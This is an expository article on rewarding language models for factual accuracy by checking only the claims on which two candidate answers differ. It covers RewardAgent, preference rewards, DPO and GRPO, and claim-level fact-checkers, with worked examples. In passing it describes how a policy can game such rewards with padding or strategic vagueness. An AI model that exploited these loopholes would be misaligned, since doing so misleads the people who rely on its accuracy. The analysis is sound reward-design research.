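# Checking Only the Factual Differences Between Candidate Answers as a Reward Signal for Language Models

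## Rewards, preference pairs and fact-checking by claims

Difference-only checking rewards language models for factual accuracy. It takes two candidate answers to the same prompt, identifies the factual claims on which they differ, looks for evidence on those claims alone, and gives the higher reward to the answer that the evidence better supports. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) described it in *Agentic Reward Modeling* as the factuality part of their RewardAgent system. They designed it to use fewer resources than checking every claim.

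Suppose someone asks a model who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize and whether she won another. The model writes two answers.

> Answer A: Marie Curie. She shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and won the chemistry prize in 1911.

> Answer B: Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. She shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. In 1913 she won the chemistry prize for discovering polonium and radium, which made her the first person to win twice.

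A claim is a single statement of fact that someone could check on its own. Counted one reasonable way, A contains six claims and B contains nine. They share five: that Curie was the first woman to win, that she shared the 1903 physics prize, that Pierre Curie shared it with her, that Becquerel did too, and that she later won in chemistry. They give different years for the chemistry prize, and B's is wrong. B also contains three true claims, about Warsaw, the reason for the second prize, and the first double winner, that A neither includes nor contradicts.

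B is longer and reads better, so a reward based on how much people like an answer may well be higher for B. Looking up all fifteen claims would expose the error, but so would looking up only the year of the chemistry prize.

### What a reward is for

A reward is a number that says how good an answer is, and a reward model is a model that produces such numbers. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score instead of text. Developers train it on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, of which an annotator chose one and rejected the other. To get from choices to scores they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

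$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101 makes no difference. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset, which pushes chosen answers up and rejected ones down. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers often enough will lower the loss, whether it is accuracy or paragraph length.

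The simplest use of a reward is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers from the policy (the model that writes the answers) and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. Peng and colleagues used n = 32 in their experiments.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the policy. It trains on preference pairs, and a reward can supply them. Peng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the policy, then took the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The older recipe fits a reward model to the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it; *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple classification-style loss on the pairs can replace both steps. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through, starts from the best possible policy for a given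 reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. That policy, π\*, takes the probability that the reference model, π_ref, gives to each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and divides the result by Z(x). Here r is the answer's reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) a constant for the prompt x that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Now put two answers to the same prompt into the Bradley-Terry formula. The Z(x) term is identical for both, so it cancels, and what is left is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

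$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The policy generates a group of more than two answers to one prompt, a reward function scores each answer, and the group's average score serves as the baseline, as *RM-R1* (2025) describes. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

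### Why preference rewards miss factual errors

Some of the trouble with preference pairs comes from the people who label them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 outputs for ten kinds of error and another group rate the same outputs for overall quality. They fitted a regression to estimate how each kind of error affected the ratings. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

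In a second experiment, the same researchers prompted models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotation of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they had less room for errors. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 2023 models, so the exact sizes of these effects may not hold for current models answering factual questions.

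Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured annotators' accuracy more directly in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They generated pairs of long factual answers, put errors into one answer of each pair, and asked three people per pair which was better. The annotators called 18% of the pairs ties. On the rest, they agreed with the known truth 76.83% of the time on average, so nearly one label in four was wrong.

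Reward models also add distortions of their own. According to earlier work summarized in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the chosen answers in preference datasets tend to be longer, so length can stand in for quality, and training against the reward greatly amplifies a slight initial skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and judges (language models prompted to score or compare answers) preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Surface features like these had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with human preferences. If that holds more widely, annotators are only partly responsible for these biases, since the models were rewarding features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

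Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLAME* that rewarding long, detailed answers also encourages false statements, because the policy learns to add detail even when it lacks the knowledge to support it.

The clearest numbers come from pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. *BiasReducer* (2026) explains that this is true of every pair in the hard setting of the benchmark RM-Bench. Peng and colleagues ran six trained reward models on the chat portion, which includes pairs that differ in factual correctness. The models picked the better answer between 72.6% and 82.7% of the time on the normal setting, but between 19.9% and 35.1% of the time on the hard setting, where guessing would give 50%.

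Not all reward models favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded correct one nearly three times as long. An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, penalised verbosity so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The bias towards confident wording was present in all five models, which scored a wrong answer significantly higher when it was stated flatly than when a hedge preceded it. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge.

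So a current reward model might rank the two Curie answers correctly just because A is short. If the dates were swapped, the same length bias would make it rank them incorrectly.

### Full fact-checking

The alternative is to leave style out of it and check the claims. Full fact-checking does this for every claim in an answer. It first splits the text: the second sentence of answer B, for instance, contains four claims. Each claim then has to make sense away from its context, so "Her second came in 1913" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913". That sentence goes to a search engine or a document store. A language model reads the results and labels the claim as supported or unsupported, and a formula turns all the labels into one score for the answer. The basic score is precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the number of all claims T:

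$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Answer A gets 6/6, or 1. Answer B gets 8/9, about 0.89.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this approach its standard form. They split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. By human labelling, ChatGPT's biographies had a precision of 58.3%. Later facts in a biography were wrong more often than earlier ones, which fits the worry about rewarding length. The score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but all three would be harder to defend for medical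 advice or contested history.

FActScore has no step for making claims self-contained, so it can produce claims like "His notable film credits include The Game", which no one can check without knowing who "his" refers to. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, adds one step that resolves such references and another that drops claims irrelevant to the prompt. It also checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia.

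Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods extract every claim, including opinions, examples and hypotheticals that no search could confirm, and then lower the answer's score for these unverifiable claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so the claims are self-contained without a separate revision step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. For each claim, it retrieves up to ten search results, and a language model uses them to judge the claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

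VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged these two categories because people who checked 320 claims against search results found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted, and the rest inconclusive. If VeriScore is used as a reward, an answer loses as much for a true claim that the search failed to confirm as for a false one.

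Precision also has an obvious loophole, which is to say very little. SAFE and VeriScore close it by adding recall, R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks, and by reporting the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that models extract for that kind of prompt. For the Curie answers, the choice of K changes which one wins. With K = 6, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.94. With K = 8, A drops to 0.86 while B stays at 0.94, so the answer with the wrong date wins. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models for factuality and found that the setting used for recall changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. It also found that all three metrics give credit for supported claims unrelated to the prompt,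 even though SAFE checks for relevance. Filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that produce long answers.

A good metric can also make a poor reward. The automatic version of FActScore estimates a model's average precision to within two percentage points of human labelling, but Min and colleagues warn that it is less reliable on individual judgements. Errors can cancel out in an average, but best-of-n selection and DPO compare individual answers, where a single wrong label can flip the order. Checking every fact is also a lot of work, since a single biography in the FActScore data contained 26 to 41 facts, each needing its own evidence.

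### The check in RewardAgent

In Peng and colleagues' RewardAgent, a language model checks factuality by first reading both answers and listing the key points on which their claims contradict each other. It then writes a search query for each point. The evidence comes either from Google or from the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall without looking anything up. The model uses this evidence to score each answer for factual accuracy. An answer's reward is the sum of this score and the score from an ordinary preference-trained reward model.

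## Why a comparison can skip the claims both answers share

Some formulas for combining claims into a score always give the same winner whether we check every claim or only the differences, but others, including precision, can give a different one.

### Scores that are sums

Suppose every claim c has a value v(c), for example +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is incorrect, and an answer's factual score r is the sum of these values. Some of an answer's claims also appear in the other answer and the rest do not, so each score has two parts:

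$$r(A) = \sum_{\text{shared}} v(c) + \sum_{\text{only in A}} v(c)$$

$$r(B) = \sum_{\text{shared}} v(c) + \sum_{\text{only in B}} v(c)$$

The first sum is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \sum_{\text{only in A}} v(c) - \sum_{\text{only in B}} v(c)$$

Claims that both answers share cancel out of the reward difference r(A) − r(B), so looking them up cannot change it. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the probability of preferring A stays the same too.

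In the Curie example, the full count gives A 6 points and B 7 (eight correct claims and one incorrect). Without the five shared claims, A has 1 point and B has 2. Either way B leads by one point, so its Bradley-Terry probability is 73%.

Skipping the shared claims can also remove some noise. A full check looks up Becquerel's share of the 1903 Nobel Prize once for each answer. If the verifier accepts the claim in A and rejects it in B, A gains two points on B even though both answers make the same claim.

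The proof assumes that a shared claim counts the same toward both answers' scores. It would fail if the score gave extra weight to an answer's main point and that point were only an aside in the other answer.

Additive rewards do exist. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model with the reward

$$r = \sum_{k} (z_k - 0.6)$$

where z_k is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it is not. A correct claim therefore adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. Liu and Wang subtract the constant to stop the model from piling up poor claims. They check every claim, but with this formula they could skip the ones that two answers share. One part of their reward is not a sum: an answer that breaks the required format, or scores too low on relevance, gets a flat −1. Someone would have to test for that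 on the whole answer.

The cancellation also carries over to training. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. For a single pair of answers, the total for the shared claims works like such a function. In a larger group, this is true only of the claims that every answer makes. If the reward is additive, these claims add the same amount to every answer's reward, so they have no effect on GRPO training, which measures each reward against the group's average.

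### Scores that are ratios

Precision is a ratio, so the claims two answers share do not cancel when their precision is compared. Suppose answers A and B share ten claims, two of which are correct. A adds one claim, which is correct, and B adds ten, of which nine are correct. B has the higher precision over all claims (11/20 against 3/11), but A has the higher precision if the shared claims are skipped (1/1 against 9/10).

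| Score | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, differences only | 1/1 = 1.00 | 9/10 = 0.90 | A |
| Precision, whole answers | 3/11 = 0.27 | 11/20 = 0.55 | B |
| Correct minus incorrect, differences only | 1 | 8 | B, by 7 |
| Correct minus incorrect, whole answers | −5 | 2 | B, by 7 |

An answer's precision is a weighted average of the precision of its shared claims and the precision of its other claims. Ten of A's eleven claims are shared, so A's score stays close to the shared claims' precision of 0.2. Only half of B's claims are shared, and its other claims raise its score. The accuracy of the shared claims can therefore change which answer scores higher, so ranking the answers by precision requires checking them. If eight of the ten shared claims were correct, B would still win, by 0.85 to 0.82, but if nine were correct, A would win, by 0.91 to 0.90.

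The one exception is when both answers contain the same number of claims, T. The difference in precision is then the difference in the number of correct claims divided by T, so the shared claims cancel again. Short answers to a narrow question may come close to meeting this condition, unlike two biographies of different lengths.

Several factual rewards are ratios. Amatya and colleagues explain that FLAME ranks answers to factual prompts by precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward with three terms,

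$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{better than a reference answer})$$

where F is the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims, and λ and μ are weights. The last term is worth μ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model.

The "+1" in the first term prevents division by zero, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also favours the answer with more claims when precision is equal. In the example it makes B win on the differences alone, by 0.82 to 0.50, as well as on the whole answers. The two results agree only because of how many shared claims happen to be correct. If all ten were correct, A would win on the whole answers, by 0.92 to 0.90, while B would still win on the differences.

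The logarithm works better because the answer with more supported claims always gets the higher value, whether or not the shared claims are counted. But the size of the lead does change. In the original example, B leads by 1.10 on the whole answers and by 1.61 on the differences. Because the reward adds this term to the others, a larger lead can change the ranking by total reward.

Using precision on the differences can also produce a cycle when there are more than two answers. Suppose A and B share two false claims. A adds one true claim, and B adds ten claims, nine of them true. C shares nothing with either and makes ten claims, seven of them true. A beats B by 1.00 to 0.90, because the comparison skips the two shared false claims. B beats C by 0.75 to 0.70, and C beats A by 0.70 to 0.33, so best-of-n selection has no winner. An additive score cannot produce a cycle, because each answer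 has a single total and every comparison is the difference between two totals. Here, correct minus incorrect gives −1 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, so B ranks first and A last.

### All-or-nothing scores

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a stricter reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They prefer this to a graded score because partial credit can reward stylistic changes that mislead the scorer.

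An all-or-nothing score gives an answer 1 if all its claims are correct and 0 if any is wrong. Let s be 1 if the shared claims contain no error and 0 otherwise, and define a and b the same way for the claims found only in A and only in B. Then r(A) = sa and r(B) = sb, so r(A) − r(B) = s(a − b). When the shared claims are all correct, checking only the differences gives the same result as checking every claim. One error in the shared claims gives both answers a score of 0, even if their other claims are all correct. This happens in the example with ten shared claims, where the additive difference check still puts B ahead by 7.

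If the difference check uses the same all-or-nothing rule, it can never reverse the ranking, whereas with precision it can. At worst, it picks a winner when the full scores are tied. This is mostly an advantage for best-of-n, because the user gets an answer either way and the check picks the better one. The benefit for training is less clear. DPO would treat the winner as a good example even though it contains an error. Under GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from a group in which every answer scored zero, because every score would equal the average.

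### Disputed and one-sided claims

Two answers can differ because they contradict each other or because one includes a claim that the other omits. The Curie answers give different years for the chemistry prize, so the year is a disputed claim. At most one answer can be right about it, and both could be wrong, for instance if A had given 1912. Only B includes Curie's birth in Warsaw, so that is a one-sided claim. It is true, and omitting it doesn't make A less accurate. Two answers can differ in dozens of one-sided claims even if neither contains an error.

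*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang et al., 2026) uses a table with a row for each answer and a column for each claim. An entry is +1 if the answer asserts the claim, −1 if it denies it, and 0 if the claim is irrelevant to it. A disputed claim has a +1 and a −1 in its column, so evidence about it raises one answer's score and lowers the other's. A one-sided claim has a +1 and a 0, so evidence changes only one score. A shared claim has two +1s, so evidence changes both scores equally and the winner stays the same.

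Zhang and colleagues use the table to choose among sixteen answers to questions about medical images. They can make only a limited number of checks, so they make the ones most likely to change the choice. They also construct an ideal case, neater than most real ones, in which 64 answers cover every combination of true and false on six claims. Checking the six claims identifies the right answer, while checking whole answers one by one takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of finding it.

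Counting one-sided claims, those that only one answer makes, can change which answer wins. In the Curie example, B wins by one point if they count, because its three extra truths outweigh the wrong year. If only the disputed year counts, A gets +1 and B gets −1, so A wins by two. Crediting every true addition encourages longer answers, which is one of the faults of preference rewards. But if additions are ignored, an invented detail goes unpenalized unless the other answer contradicts it. In the example with ten shared claims, all the additions could be one-sided, and a check limited to contradictions would then have nothing to look up.

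RewardAgent focuses on disputed claims by searching for evidence only on contradictions between the answers. But its verification prompt contains both complete answers along with the evidence, and the model scores each answer from 1 to 10. Claims that only one answer makes, or even claims both share, can therefore influence the scores. The cancellation proof is a good reason to focus a check on disputed claims, but it does not guarantee that RewardAgent's scores match those of a full check.

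### Refereed computation

Computer scientists have used a similar shortcut since the late 1980s to let a weak computer check the work of more powerful ones. In the version from *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client gives the same program to several servers. If two servers return different results, their computations must have diverged at some step. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a way to find that step. Each server commits to short fingerprints of the machine's state, and a referee uses binary search to find a step where the fingerprints match before it and differ after it. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. The referee then runs only that step and rejects the server that got it wrong. The client is certain to get the correct result as long as at least one server is honest.

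Little of that certainty carries over to prose and search results. One step settles the servers' whole dispute because the program is deterministic and both start from the same state. The claims in an answer do not follow from each other in this way, and two answers can differ in many unrelated places. The referee can also run the disputed step itself, whereas a fact-checker depends on documents that may be wrong, ambiguous or missing. Honest servers should produce identical results, but two accurate writers will almost never produce the same text. Even for the servers, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, had to write a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations, because different hardware can round the same calculation differently. Most importantly, nothing ensures that either answer is right. Arun and colleagues note that their protocol accepts a wrong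 result if every server is dishonest, and that it finds no dispute when the results match.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a problem closer to comparing answers, which is how to choose the more accurate of two models when checking the truth is expensive, as with laboratory tests of predicted protein interactions. When every error counts equally, one can sample only inputs on which the models disagree and pick the model with fewer errors on them. To guarantee, with high probability, an error rate within a factor of 1 + ε of the better model's, the number of samples has to grow roughly with 1/ε². This works because both models are tested on the same inputs, so the inputs on which they agree add equally to both error counts. Two free-form answers don't address a shared list of questions, so precision can be a misleading way to compare them.

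### What the comparison leaves out

Checking only the differences cannot measure how accurate an answer is overall. B leads A by seven points whether two of the ten shared claims are correct or all ten are. This does not matter for best-of-n and DPO, which depend only on which answer is better, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the policy is becoming more accurate, or whether the best of 32 answers is good enough to show to users.

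For the same reason, scores cannot be compared across prompts. A lead of seven points on one prompt and one point on another does not mean the model knows more about the first subject. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula already have this limitation.

Absolute scores also have weaknesses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warn that a judge grading one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that changing the judge is likely to shift these grades more than pairwise results. Giving up absolute scores may therefore be reasonable when the only task is to choose between answers.

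The more serious loss is that the comparison misses errors common to both answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took the model's most likely answer and fifteen random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all sixteen had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. If that pattern continues, comparing a model's own answers will miss a growing share of its remaining errors.

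Tan and colleagues also tested error detectors, including one that looks for disagreement in meaning between samples. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Difference-only checking also depends on disagreement, so it should also miss self-consistent errors.

These were short answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, while Peng and colleagues sampled at 1.0, which produces more variety. But a pair shares an error when just two samples agree on it, rather than sixteen. Shared errors in pairs should therefore be more common than self-consistent ones, and training on the differences gives the policy no direct incentive to drop them.

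Comparing answers from different models should help catch errors that one model repeats across its answers. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When the second model answers differently, the error becomes a disputed claim that the check can find. Peng and colleagues built some of their training pairs this way, from four answers per prompt by various models. The pairs they built from the policy's own answers are more likely to share errors that the check misses.

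## Finding the factual differences between two answers

A difference check can only look up the differences it has found. RewardAgent finds them with a single call to a language model, and Peng and colleagues published the prompt.

### RewardAgent's prompt

The model receives the two answers without the question and has to identify "one key points of contradiction or inconsistency between the claims". It returns a Python list containing "only the most significant differences between the two answers". If it finds no inconsistencies, it returns an empty list, so there is nothing to search for.

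The prompt's wording is ambiguous. "One key points" could mean one point or several, though the request for a list suggests several. The prompt also switches between contradictions and differences, but a claim that appears in only one answer is a difference and not a contradiction. Only contradictions seem to count on a natural reading, because the rule about the empty list and the next prompt, which turns the list into search queries, both refer to inconsistencies. Another model, or the same model in another run, might still list anything that stands out.

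Leaving out the question can create false contradictions. Suppose someone asks for a woman who has won a Nobel Prize, and the answers are "Marie Curie" and "Toni Morrison". Both are correct, but without the question they seem to contradict each other. The model also has trouble telling which differences are most significant when it can't see what the person asked. It does see the question in the next step, but by then its task is to write a query for every item on the list.

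The model summarizes the differences in its own words rather than quoting the answers, and no step checks that the answers make the claims a summary attributes to them. It is unknown how often the list is right. Peng and colleagues tested the value of the factuality check by replacing all of it with a single scoring call, so their results do not show how much finding the differences contributes on its own.

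### What a search for contradictions misses

Suppose someone asks for a short history of an invented lighthouse, and a model writes two answers.

> Answer A: The lighthouse opened in 1912 and is 31 metres tall. Its first keeper was Thomas Hale.

> Answer B: The lighthouse opened in the 1910s and is 24 metres tall. Its first keeper may have been Thomas Hale. In 1938 a fire destroyed the lamp room, killed two men and closed the light for a year.

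In fact the lighthouse opened in 1912, is 24 metres tall, had Hale as its first keeper, and never had a fire.

| Point | Answer A | Answer B | Truth | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 31 metres | 24 metres | 24 metres | Yes |
| Opening | 1912 | the 1910s | 1912 | No |
| First keeper | Hale | perhaps Hale | Hale | No |
| Fire | no mention | three claims | no fire | No |

A model that lists only contradictions will list the height but not the invented fire in B, because A doesn't mention a fire. The search then shows that B is right about the height, so B wins. Suppose a full check instead scores each answer by its correct claims minus its incorrect ones, and accepts both the vague date and the hedged name as correct. A then gets 2 − 1 = 1 and B gets 3 − 3 = 0, so the full check would choose A. RewardAgent might still detect the invented fire when it scores the complete answers,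 but all its evidence would be about the height.

A's "1912" and B's "the 1910s" are compatible, but they aren't a shared claim. The argument for skipping shared claims applies only when both versions must be true or false together. Here, "the 1910s" must be true if "1912" is, but it can also be true when "1912" is false. If the lighthouse had opened in 1914, A would be wrong and B right, even though the two dates don't contradict each other.

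The hedge has much the same effect. If the first keeper had been someone else, A's statement would have been false and B's only unhelpful. A model could therefore avoid disputes by being vague or hedging, and a check for contradictions would not penalise it. Looking up these points anyway would not encourage precision, because the vaguer answer can never do worse on them. Encouraging precision would require a separate reward for being informative.

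A more direct way to catch the claim about the fire is to ask for claims that only one answer makes, as well as contradictions. This would add three searches here, and perhaps dozens when the answers are long.

### Splitting the answers into claims first

Another way to find claims that appear in only one answer is to split each answer into claims, match the two lists, and keep the claims without a match. This gives a more complete list than asking a model for the main contradictions, but it depends on splitting both answers the same way.

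Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, and it split fewer than half of them into identical lists of claims. This is a strict test, because the answers in their benchmark typically contained 25 to 30 claims and a single change makes the lists differ. If each of 25 claims had a 97% chance of coming out the same in both runs, only 47% of the lists would match. A 3% error rate may not matter much for an average over hundreds of answers, but in a comparison of two answers it would create 0.75 false differences on average, when there may be only one or two real ones. Two answers that express the same facts in different words would probably produce more false differences.

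Two annotators independently checked 300 of the extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims at all. In one biography of a singer, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and labelled them as supported. In another biography, it counted the statement that a woman was a community leader twice, because the sentence appeared once with "a" and once with "an". Duplicates like this interfere with cancelling shared claims. If A's list contains a fact twice and B's contains it once, one copy is left over and looks like an extra claim in A.

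The size of a claim also depends on the splitting method. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, ran several methods on the same texts. On single sentences from one set of biographies, the same Llama model produced 10.76 claims per sentence with FActScore's prompt and 2.49 with VeriScore's. When comparing two answers, the danger is that the same method splits them differently. It might turn Curie's shared physics prize into one claim for A and three for B, and a simple matching step would then report differences that don't exist.

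Splitting sentences too finely can also hide a real difference. Suppose one answer says a keeper resigned because of a fire and another says he resigned before it. If both sentences are split into "the keeper resigned" and "there was a fire", the answers appear to agree. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by identifying causes, time order, comparisons and other relations before the model splits the sentence.

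They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split text into claims suited to the model that checks them. Its training reward combined correct formatting, the accuracy of the resulting verdicts, and a checklist of what makes a good claim. It produced an average of 8.14 claims per text, and the verdicts reached a macro-F1 score, which weights supported and unsupported texts equally, of 71.75%, against 69.76% with VeriScore's prompt. Better splitting therefore helped by only about two points, and the tests measured how well single texts could be verified, not whether two answers would get matching claims.

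Even perfect lists of claims would not reveal every contradiction. Suppose A says that Curie was born in 1867 and died in 1934, and B says that she died in 1934 at the age of 70. No single claim in A contradicts any single claim in B, but subtracting A's birth year from the shared year of death shows that she could not have reached 70. A program that compares claims two at a time would miss this conflict, but a model that reads both answers together might detect it.

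Finding contradictions becomes harder as the amount of text grows. Two lists of 25 claims already allow 625 pairings. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies* (2025) addresses the problem of finding a fact in a whole corpus, such as Wikipedia, that contradicts a given fact from the same corpus. Earlier researchers had mostly worked with pairs of sentences or single documents. Two long answers are much closer to these easier cases, but the model still has to find the conflicting sentences before it can compare them.

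### Exact quotations and aligned claims

*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter way to find disagreements. Its system, DDRG (Disagreement-Driven Verification Guided by Reasoning Graphs), compares reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes to reach an answer. The usual way to use several traces is to vote on their final answers. DDRG starts from the vote among three traces and looks for a reason to overturn it.

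First, the model picks out the steps that support each trace's conclusion and notes which steps depend on which. It gives only the step numbers, and a program copies the text, so the model cannot misquote it. The model then aligns steps from different traces that concern the same quantity, entity, relation or proposition. Where aligned steps conflict, it records the two quotations and writes a question whose answer would settle the conflict.

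At most three of these disputes go to a second model, the verifier, which does not see the final answers or the result of the vote. This should make it harder for the verifier to favor the more popular answer, although a quotation can still contain a trace's final number. The verifier works out its own answer to the question before it assesses the two claims. It can then decide that the left claim is correct, the right claim is correct, both are wrong, the two are equivalent, or it cannot tell.

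In one test problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, and another 60 leave. The question is how many return when all the bees still outside come back. The three traces ended with 90, 15 and 75, and the tie-break picked 90. That trace had added 30 and 60 without subtracting the 15 that had already returned, while another had calculated (30 − 15) + 60. The verifier chose the second calculation, and the model, given this result, wrote a new solution that ended with 75. DDRG allows one such rewrite, and only if the verifier has rejected a step that the winning answer depended on; otherwise it keeps the answer chosen by the vote.

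Liu and colleagues tested DDRG on 4,868 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, logic and medicine. Both methods used the same traces.

| Model | Voting | DDRG | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.09% | 72.74% | 63 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.17% | 66.58% | 38 | 7 |

The gains are small, partly because DDRG changes nothing when all three traces agree. On questions where they disagreed, accuracy rose from 48.55% to 50.90% for Qwen and from 49.61% to 51.03% for Llama. Most fixes recovered an answer that one of the traces had already reached. For Qwen, DDRG fixed 60 of the 442 wrong votes where at least one trace had the correct answer, and three of the 864 where none did.

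The verifier examined 3,869 disputes from Qwen's traces and reached a usable decision for one side in 1,241, about a third. It also made mistakes. On one logic problem, two of the three traces were right, but the verifier missed a contradiction and DDRG replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Exact quotation guarantees that a trace contains a claim, but the verifier can still misjudge that claim.

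It is also unclear how much the alignment itself contributes. The verifier had 30 billion parameters, while the models that wrote the traces had seven or eight billion, so some of the gain may come from using a larger model. On a subset of 160 questions, voting got 116 right and DDRG 118. A version without the links between steps got 117, and one that could act on any rejected step got 119. These differences are too small to show that either feature matters.

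DDRG's verifier retrieves nothing and has to settle each dispute by derivation from the problem statement, which is possible for the bees but not for the height of a lighthouse. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well a search engine would settle factual disputes. The rules for finding disputes would be easier to reuse with retrieval. They tell the verifier not to prefer a claim for its extra detail, and not to treat claims about different quantities or periods as contradictory merely because they differ. Under these rules, "1912" and "the 1910s" should not count as a conflict. The rules would still miss the invented fire, because A contains no claim to align it with.

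### Comparing answers without evidence

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to recall the contents of a set of stories. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was a reference answer written from the source text, and the rejected answer was the model's own answer to the same question. Many of the rejected answers were correct and differed only in style, so ordinary DPO would have taught the model to avoid true statements. To find these pairs, Yamamoto and Kawahara had GPT-5-mini score each pair's factual agreement from 0 to 1. They treated the rejected answer as wrong if the score was below 0.5.

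The score has two versions. In the first, the judge sees the question and both answers, and has to ignore differences in format, length and level of detail. In the second, the judge also sees the story and rates the rejected answer against it.

| Score on 26,291 multiple-choice pairs | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Below 0.5 (counted as wrong) | about 11% | about 33% |

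About 36% of the pairs that looked nearly equivalent without the story scored below 0.7 when the judge was also given the story. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to differences in nuance, causes and character description that the judge could not see from the answers alone. The second score can also catch errors in details that the reference answer leaves out, which are one-sided claims like the fire.

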